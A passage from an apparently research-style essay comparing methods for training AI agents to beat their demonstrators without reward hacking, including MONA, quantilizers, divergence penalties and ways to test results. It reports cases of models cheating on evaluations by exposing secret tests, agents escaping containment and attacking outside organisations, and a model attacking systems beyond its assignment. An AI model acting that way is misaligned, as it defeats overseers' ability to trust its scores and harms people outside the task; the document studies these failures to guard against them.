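One reply is that overseers see the action as well as the berries, so they can object to an agent seizing a neighbour's land without forecasting anything. Ngo answers that overseers watching that closely could also give a low reward in ordinary RL. That is true of the bad behaviour they notice. When they notice nothing wrong, ordinary RL still credits the preparatory step with the later reward, whereas MONA gives it only the approval it seemed to deserve at the time.

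Ngo also argues that judging actions in advance makes the agent less capable. If an agent emails a client, it may be impossible to tell whether the email was wise until the client replies. Ordinary RL can wait for the reply before rewarding the email, but the overseer in MONA has to judge it immediately. Waiting would improve the judgement, but it would also lead the overseer to reward a dishonest email that pleased the client, because the overseer would be crediting the email for its outcome by hand, as ordinary RL does automatically.

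MONA's defenders accept this drawback, and its size depends on the task. It is small for a project that takes decades, because nobody can wait for the outcome under any method, so someone has to judge the early steps by forecast. If a task finishes in a minute and has a reliable score, giving up that score is a serious loss for a small safety benefit.

### Foreseeing the score but not the route

Filan pointed out that MONA works worst when the overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high score but not that the agent will get the score dishonestly. For example, an agent might propose a complicated company structure, and the overseer might approve because they correctly predict large profits but don't see that the profits will come from fraud. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score has no special reason to approve of the action, and one who also foresees the dishonesty will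 disapprove.

Lindner accepted that this would defeat MONA but thought it unlikely, because the overseer would have to be very good at predicting the future yet fail to notice that the path was bad. Lindner couldn't think of many convincing stories in which a person did that. He agreed, though, that a prediction market could fail this way. If all the traders think like the overseer, the market may be safe, but a few traders who spot the hack could be enough to raise the forecast.

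In Filan's second example, which doesn't involve a market, the agent delegates the work to another program, a company or a person, with instructions to achieve some goal. The overseer finds the goal reasonable and knows that the delegate is competent, so the overseer can predict that the delegate will succeed, but not how. A rule against delegating wouldn't help much, because delegation is hard to define. Even asking a friend for help could count, since the friend would also be working towards the goal.

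Lindner replied that this overseer has in effect approved of anything that achieves the goal, which brings the outcome reward back into the approval. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said his team had no general answer.

Lindner is probably right that unaided people seldom predict a score accurately without understanding how it comes about. But designers have a strong incentive to give overseers better forecasts, because these let the agent learn more. If the forecasts improve faster than the overseer's understanding, the overseer ends up in the position Filan describes. Delegation, which is normal for AI agents and in organisations, has the same effect.

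To illustrate how training could drift gradually towards fooling the overseer, Filan imagined an agent that designs chemicals, one of which happens to make people slightly woozy and more generous with approval. An overseer who foresees giving a good rating later might give one now. Lindner couldn't rule this out, but he thought that an overseer who saw the forecast before taking the chemical would be more suspicious than one whose judgement it had already affected.

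### Good strategies that an overseer would reject

Caution about unfamiliar strategies can prevent a model from learning good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which they think would have been difficult or impossible for AlphaGo to learn under MONA because nobody could have foreseen how strong it was.

Filan doubts that Move 37 is the best example. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time after seeing it, which suggests he did not consider it an obvious blunder. Filan guesses that a strong amateur would have rated the move poorly, but that a top professional in 2016 might have rated it well after seeing it. Lindner adds that a team of experts could debate such a move before rating it. Whether MONA could have taught the move therefore depends on who the overseer is and how long they think about it.

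Some of the openings that Go programs discovered are better examples. According to Filan, people often couldn't see why such a move was good until they had followed the game for about ten more moves and found that their own best replies failed. An overseer who rates only the first move would reject it. With a horizon of ten moves, the overseer would instead rate the later position, where the advantage is easier to see, and training would reinforce the opening move that led to it. A typical game has about 200 moves, so ten is still a fairly short horizon.

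A longer horizon is harmless in Go because the rules decide who won. In a task with a faulty score, ten steps may be enough for an agent to prepare a hack and collect the reward. A longer horizon could therefore help an agent learn to block a camera, as well as helping it learn useful strategies such as a surprising opening in Go.

Filan's proposed Go experiment could measure how much performance an agent loses in practice. For the overseer, he suggested a program that plays about as well as a 5-dan amateur, perhaps with a few moves of look-ahead. Varying the look-ahead would show how much each extra move helps. Lindner wasn't ready to commit his laboratory to the project, but he thought a graduate student could do it with open-source Go programs. Because Go has an exact score, the experiment would measure lost performance but wouldn't test safety.

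Outside Go, an overseer who can't tell whether an unfamiliar strategy is a discovery or a hack has to weigh the two possibilities. In the constructed example, suppose the overseer thinks a strategy is C with probability $p$ and otherwise D. Approving it gives an expected true return of $0.9p$, while the familiar strategy B gives 0.7, so approval is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 78%. If D were harmful, with a true return of −10, $p$ would have to exceed 98%. That overseer should reject most strategies they don't understand, including many that would have been excellent.

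## Testing the result and choosing between the methods

An overseer who rejects an unfamiliar strategy never finds out whether it would have worked. After training, designers can look at what the model achieves, but they need a measure that the model hasn't learned to exploit.

### Keeping a trusted measure out of training

The most direct test is to withhold a trusted measure from training and plot it beside the measured reward as training proceeds. In the programming task of Farquhar and colleagues, the model trained with ordinary RL scored higher than the other model on measured reward but lower on the withheld tests, so choosing by training score would have meant choosing the worse model. Designers need the trusted measure for only a sample of attempts, so it can be slow and expensive. For code, it could be a week of use by experienced programmers.

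If the measured reward and the trusted measure rise together, the improvement is probably real, but if the measured reward keeps rising while the trusted measure stalls, the model is probably exploiting the score. When the two measures share a scale, the gap between them can give an earlier warning. In the constructed example, choosing the best of 100 attempts instead of the best of 10 still raises the true return, but it also widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.10, well before the true return falls.

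Testing a model on new problems isn't enough to detect reward hacking if the scorer stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training problems and badly elsewhere. A model that has learned to write trivial tests will write them for new problems too, and its measured reward will stay high.

As with audits of demonstrations, finding rare hacks takes large samples. If a model hacks in one of every 200 attempts, experts have to check about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a hack.

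Designers who use the trusted measure to choose between versions of a model also start to optimise that measure. Suppose they compare 50 equally good versions, each with a standard error of 0.02. The version with the highest score will look about 0.045 better than it is, so they need a second withheld sample for the final figure.

Sometimes designers can work out the highest score that acceptable behaviour could earn. In the loan task, decisions that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, so a model that averaged well above 0.4 had to be using nationality.

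A trusted measure can still miss failures if the test tasks are too short or too tidy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It now argues that tests should match real use in the mix and length of tasks. It reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, although tests built from past incidents may not cover new kinds of failure.

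### Changing an input that shouldn't matter

Designers can test whether a forbidden or irrelevant fact affects a model's decisions by changing only that fact and running the model again. Farquhar and colleagues did this with nationality in the loan task. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model's summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", although she had only $355 left over. When it described her as English, the summary stressed how little disposable income she had. Neither summary mentioned nationality, and a monitor who read only one of them would have had little reason to object.

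Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the test needs a baseline. If decisions change in 4% of repeat runs with the same input and in 30% of runs with a new nationality, nationality almost certainly matters. The test covers only facts that somebody thinks to change, and it can understate an effect if other clues to nationality, such as a Welsh surname, stay in place.

Designers can also vary the scoring. If a coding agent's success rate falls sharply when they swap the visible tests for equivalent ones, the agent was probably overfitting to the visible tests.

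### Comparing with the best demonstrator

Beating the demonstrators' average is a weak result if some of them are much better than others. But comparing the model with the best one can make it look worse than it is. Suppose ten demonstrators each have a true success rate of 60%, and each attempts 25 tasks. The luckiest will score about 75%. A model with a true success rate of 65% is better than all ten, but it will usually look worse than the apparent best. Picking the best demonstrator on one set of tasks and comparing the model with them on another avoids this problem.

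The second set has to be large. Designers need about 1,500 tasks for the demonstrator and as many for the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level. They should also report how much time and how many attempts each side had, since a model that submits the best of 100 attempts has an advantage over a person who gets one.

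### How far the scoring rule can move a result

Even with good tasks, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

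METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that stated the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

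| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Suppose, for example, that in 100 attempts at long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 30, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if they count as success. A 30% rate implies a time horizon shorter than these tasks, and a 70% rate implies a longer one.

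Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well in those attempts as in the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too capable. METR also lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks this way, which is why the interval is so wide.

Transformer notes that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

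Anyone testing a model trained to beat its demonstrators should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results and report the cheating rate separately. Even then, these rules handle only detected cheating. METR warns that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

This makes low hacking rates hard to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports late-2026 tests by the startup Gray Swan in 25 scenarios with exploitable scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but the 0.8% is weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would behave well in other settings, since 25 scenarios can't cover many kinds of hack.

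### The worked example side by side

The next table shows the main results from the constructed example, in which C is the excellent strategy and D interferes with the check. The best possible true return is 0.9.

| Method | Setting | Measured reward | True return | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Exact copy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.1% |
| Imitation | Temperature near zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
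| Best of several attempts | 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1% |
| Best of several attempts | 100 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Best of several attempts | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 63% |
| Lower confidence bound | 1,000 demonstrations | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Lower confidence bound | 10,000 demonstrations | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Lower confidence bound | 100,000 demonstrations | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Quantilizer | $q$ = 20% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5% |
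| Quantilizer | $q$ = 1% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 10% |
| KL penalty | $\lambda$ = 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10% |
| KL penalty | $\lambda$ = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 37% |
| Chi-squared penalty | $\lambda$ = 0.031 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 3% |
| MONA | Earlier overseer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| MONA | Stronger overseer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| MONA | Predictor of measured reward | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Ordinary RL | Whole task | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

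Four settings have a measured reward of 0.90 or 0.91, but their true returns range from 0.53 to 0.90. Unlike the measured reward, a withheld measure can separate them. The table also shows that most methods can do well or badly depending on the setting, so choosing a method also requires a way to choose its setting.

The methods also need different inputs and fail in different ways.

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Main assumption | Source of improvement | Typical failure | Cost |
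|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Demonstrations | Return close to the demonstrator's | A good copy exists among the candidate policies | Fewer random errors; combined skills | Copies shared mistakes | Low; no reward needed |
| Inferred reward | Demonstrations plus a ranking or list of features | Beats the demonstrator if errors in the reward are small enough | The reward stays accurate in new states | Pursues the demonstrator's aims more effectively | Exploits errors far from the data | RL and a safe place to practise |
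| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | Live rewards and a mentor | Eventually matches the mentor; probably avoids a given new disaster | The true environment is among its models | Patterns the mentor overlooks | Avoids good but unfamiliar actions | Impractical in its full form |
| Pessimistic offline RL | Recorded actions and rewards | Close to the best strategy the data cover well | Recorded rewards reflect the real aim | Joins good parts of different attempts | Adopts a well-documented hack | Training only; no new attempts |
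| Quantilizer | An imitator and a score | Expected harm at most $1/q$ times the demonstrator's | Harm is never negative | Selects the demonstrator's best behaviour | Makes rare hacks more common | About $1/q$ attempts for each one used |
| KL or chi-squared penalty | An imitator and a score | For chi-squared, real improvement if the measured gain is large enough | The score correlates with the true reward | Moves towards higher-scoring behaviour | A weak penalty lets hacks through | RL plus a search for the right strength |
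| MONA | Approval for each step | Measured return at least the expert's, with ideal approval | The overseer judges steps well without seeing outcomes | People recognise plans they couldn't devise | Approved hacks; missed discoveries | Many judgements |
| Ordinary RL | A reward for the whole task | Highest measured reward, if training succeeds | Measured and true rewards agree | Any strategy it can find | Multi-step hacks | Many attempts |

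MONA needs less computation for each update, but Lindner told Filan that collecting approval probably uses more resources than this saves. In some experiments, though, MONA made good first steps easier to discover. Reinforcing those steps led the agent to explore from better positions, so it learned from fewer attempts.

### Can anyone rank the methods?

In his interview with Lindner, Filan suggested that conservative methods, mainly pessimistic agents like Cohen's, would perform worst, followed by MONA, then quantilizers, with unrestricted optimisation performing best. He thought quantilizers would need stronger assumptions than MONA and be harder to set up, and that with some settings they would probably perform only as well as MONA.

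Lindner agreed that MONA could outperform the conservative methods, since approval lets an agent plan ahead without pursuing outcomes that nobody understands. But he didn't think either MONA or quantilizers were clearly better than the other. Both have parameters that trade performance against safety, and he wanted experiments comparing them. The constructed example fits his view, because the best quantilizer beats MONA when MONA uses the earlier overseer and loses when it uses the stronger one. Real tasks might still favour one method consistently.

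Farquhar and colleagues object to quantilizers because the share $q$ and the distribution to draw from are hard to choose. They also point out that a penalty for distance from an initial policy does not depend on how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. These criticisms are fair, but choosing the approval in MONA is similarly difficult, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* treats it as an open problem.

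People also disagree about whether approval is riskier than imitation. Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, thinks the two have roughly the same risk profile. He is talking about process-based RL, in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's evaluation and not on what happens when the agent carries it out. He would use it to distil the results of a slower, amplified system into a model, because he expects pure imitation to perform much worse and to copy irrelevant quirks. He would also rather train a small model this way than get the same performance from a larger imitator. He would change his mind if he saw evidence that process-based RL makes deceptive alignment more likely at the same level of capability.

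A critic replied that changing the objective is more likely to cause trouble than enlarging an imitator, though neither is likely to. The critic also questioned what it means for a reward not to depend on consequences. If an overseer discusses a proposed plan with a large group before rating it, the proposal has already had consequences, and training can teach the model to influence the discussion. This is a good reason to treat a long deliberation as part of the environment, even if nobody has carried out the plan.

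Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates imitation from approval more sharply by comparing two versions of amplification. In the imitative version, the next model copies the assisted person's answers, as in the contract example. With unlimited training, this approaches a huge tree of people consulting one another, so people do all the thinking. In the approval-based version, the next model gives whatever answers the assisted person rates most highly. The tree then contains models optimised for approval at every level, and Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a system pursues the right aims.

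He also worries that approval rewards a model for fooling the overseer, which could make it more deceptive or harder to inspect. But he thinks the model may learn faster from approval and produce ideas that no person would have had. Approval might also produce a more helpful assistant, which would improve oversight. If the model's ideas are persuasive but bad, approval could look better than imitation until their flaws appear, which could take years.

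Hubinger mentions a version of approval that removes most of the difference between it and imitation. The overseer decides on an answer before seeing the model's, then rates the model by how close it came. In the limit this is the same as imitation, and the chance of a better answer is lost. So the extra risk and the extra benefit of approval both come from the overseer being able to reward something they wouldn't have done. Christiano may be right that this risk is small when overseers are careful, but if the overseer is wrong, approval doesn't limit how often a hack occurs, whereas imitation limits it to roughly the demonstrator's rate.

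### What developers do

The companies that build the largest models rely heavily on outcome rewards. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an October 2026 article in Fortune, reports that these companies run tens of thousands of RL exercises at once. Other AI models help set up and monitor the exercises, so staff can watch scores rise without seeing any bad habits the model has picked up. Lindner said in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often got a reward only at the end. Where developers rewarded individual steps, they usually still trained on the sum of those rewards.

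The reward often comes from a language model. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes graders that read a record of the model's work and give scores that count towards its reward. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, found that including feedback on the model's written reasoning can improve agents when optimisation is light. METR nevertheless praised OpenAI for not training on that reasoning, because doing so can teach a model to hide its intentions. Redwood's review concerns a case where OpenAI did so by accident.

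Scoring rules can encourage cheating even when nobody rewards it deliberately. Financiarul describes how the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors analysed a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. An agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

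A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose success and undetected cheating earn a reward of 1, while honest failure and detected cheating earn 0. If the designers catch 99% of cheating, an agent that can't succeed honestly expects 0.01 from cheating and 0 from honesty, so it does better by cheating. If detected cheating instead earns −0.1, the expected reward from cheating becomes $0.01 - 0.099 = -0.089$, and honesty is better. But ordinary RL with this penalty also rewards the agent for avoiding detection.

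Rewarding a model for taking shortcuts can also affect its behaviour in other settings. According to Financiarul, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, and the model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

Developers have also added checks around training. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test that its Astra model had to pass before wider internal use, and it monitors the full record of the model's actions and written reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. These measures may catch hacks, but they don't remove the incentive to learn them.

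In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought the possible harm was still too limited to justify giving up good strategies that an overseer can't foresee. They recommended improving monitoring first and fixing hacks as they appeared. This works only if someone notices the hack, can correct it without breaking the model, and can replace the model before it does serious damage.

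They make an exception for cases where the designers don't trust their monitor and even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They argue that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

By late 2026, the case for relying on monitoring and repairs had weakened. According to a Fortune report relayed by Financiarul, the Hugging Face attack was one of more than 100 incidents in which agents escaped containment and attacked outside organisations. These incidents are a reason to test MONA on realistic agents, but they don't show that MONA would have prevented the attacks, since its published tests used two-step language tasks and a gridworld.

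### Matching the method to the task

Ordinary RL is a reasonable choice when the score is exact and failed attempts do little harm, as in Go. If matching a good demonstrator is enough, imitation is simpler and gives the model no score to exploit.

Pessimistic offline RL is the natural choice when designers have many recordings of mixed quality with reliable rewards but can't safely let the model experiment. An inferred reward suits tasks where people can rank attempts but can't write down what makes one better, if the designers can train the model in a simulator and check behaviour that is far from the demonstrations. Quantilizers and divergence penalties suit tasks where the score is accurate for ordinary behaviour, especially if an audit shows that the demonstrator rarely hacks the score.

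MONA is most useful when a task has many steps, the final score can be manipulated, and an overseer can judge individual steps. If the overseer can't judge the steps, MONA helps little. When some mistakes are too serious to learn from by trial and error, a mentor who can take over is worth the delay.

Most of these methods can be combined. Imitation usually comes first, because it gives the later stages a competent policy to start from. Designers can then limit how far approval moves the policy. In the constructed example, suppose a quantilizer with $q$ at 20% ranks the strategies by approval instead of measured reward. Its true return is 0.69 with the earlier overseer, 0.71 with the stronger one and 0.71 with the predictor that favours D. MONA alone gives 0.7, 0.9 and 0 in the same three cases. The limit lowers the true return by 0.19 when the overseer is excellent and raises it by 0.71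 when the overseer is fooled.

Lindner suggested another combination but hadn't tested it. The agent is uncertain how much of an untrusted reward it will receive and plans cautiously, while approval supplies the foresight that caution would otherwise remove. Simple restrictions, such as stopping a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files, can also rule out some harms directly.

Some remedies work against each other. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing overseers the simulated results of an AI system's advice before they rate it. This may improve judgements of a single reply, but in a longer task it makes approval depend on outcomes again, which restores the incentive for multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and to deal with flattery by giving overseers better help.
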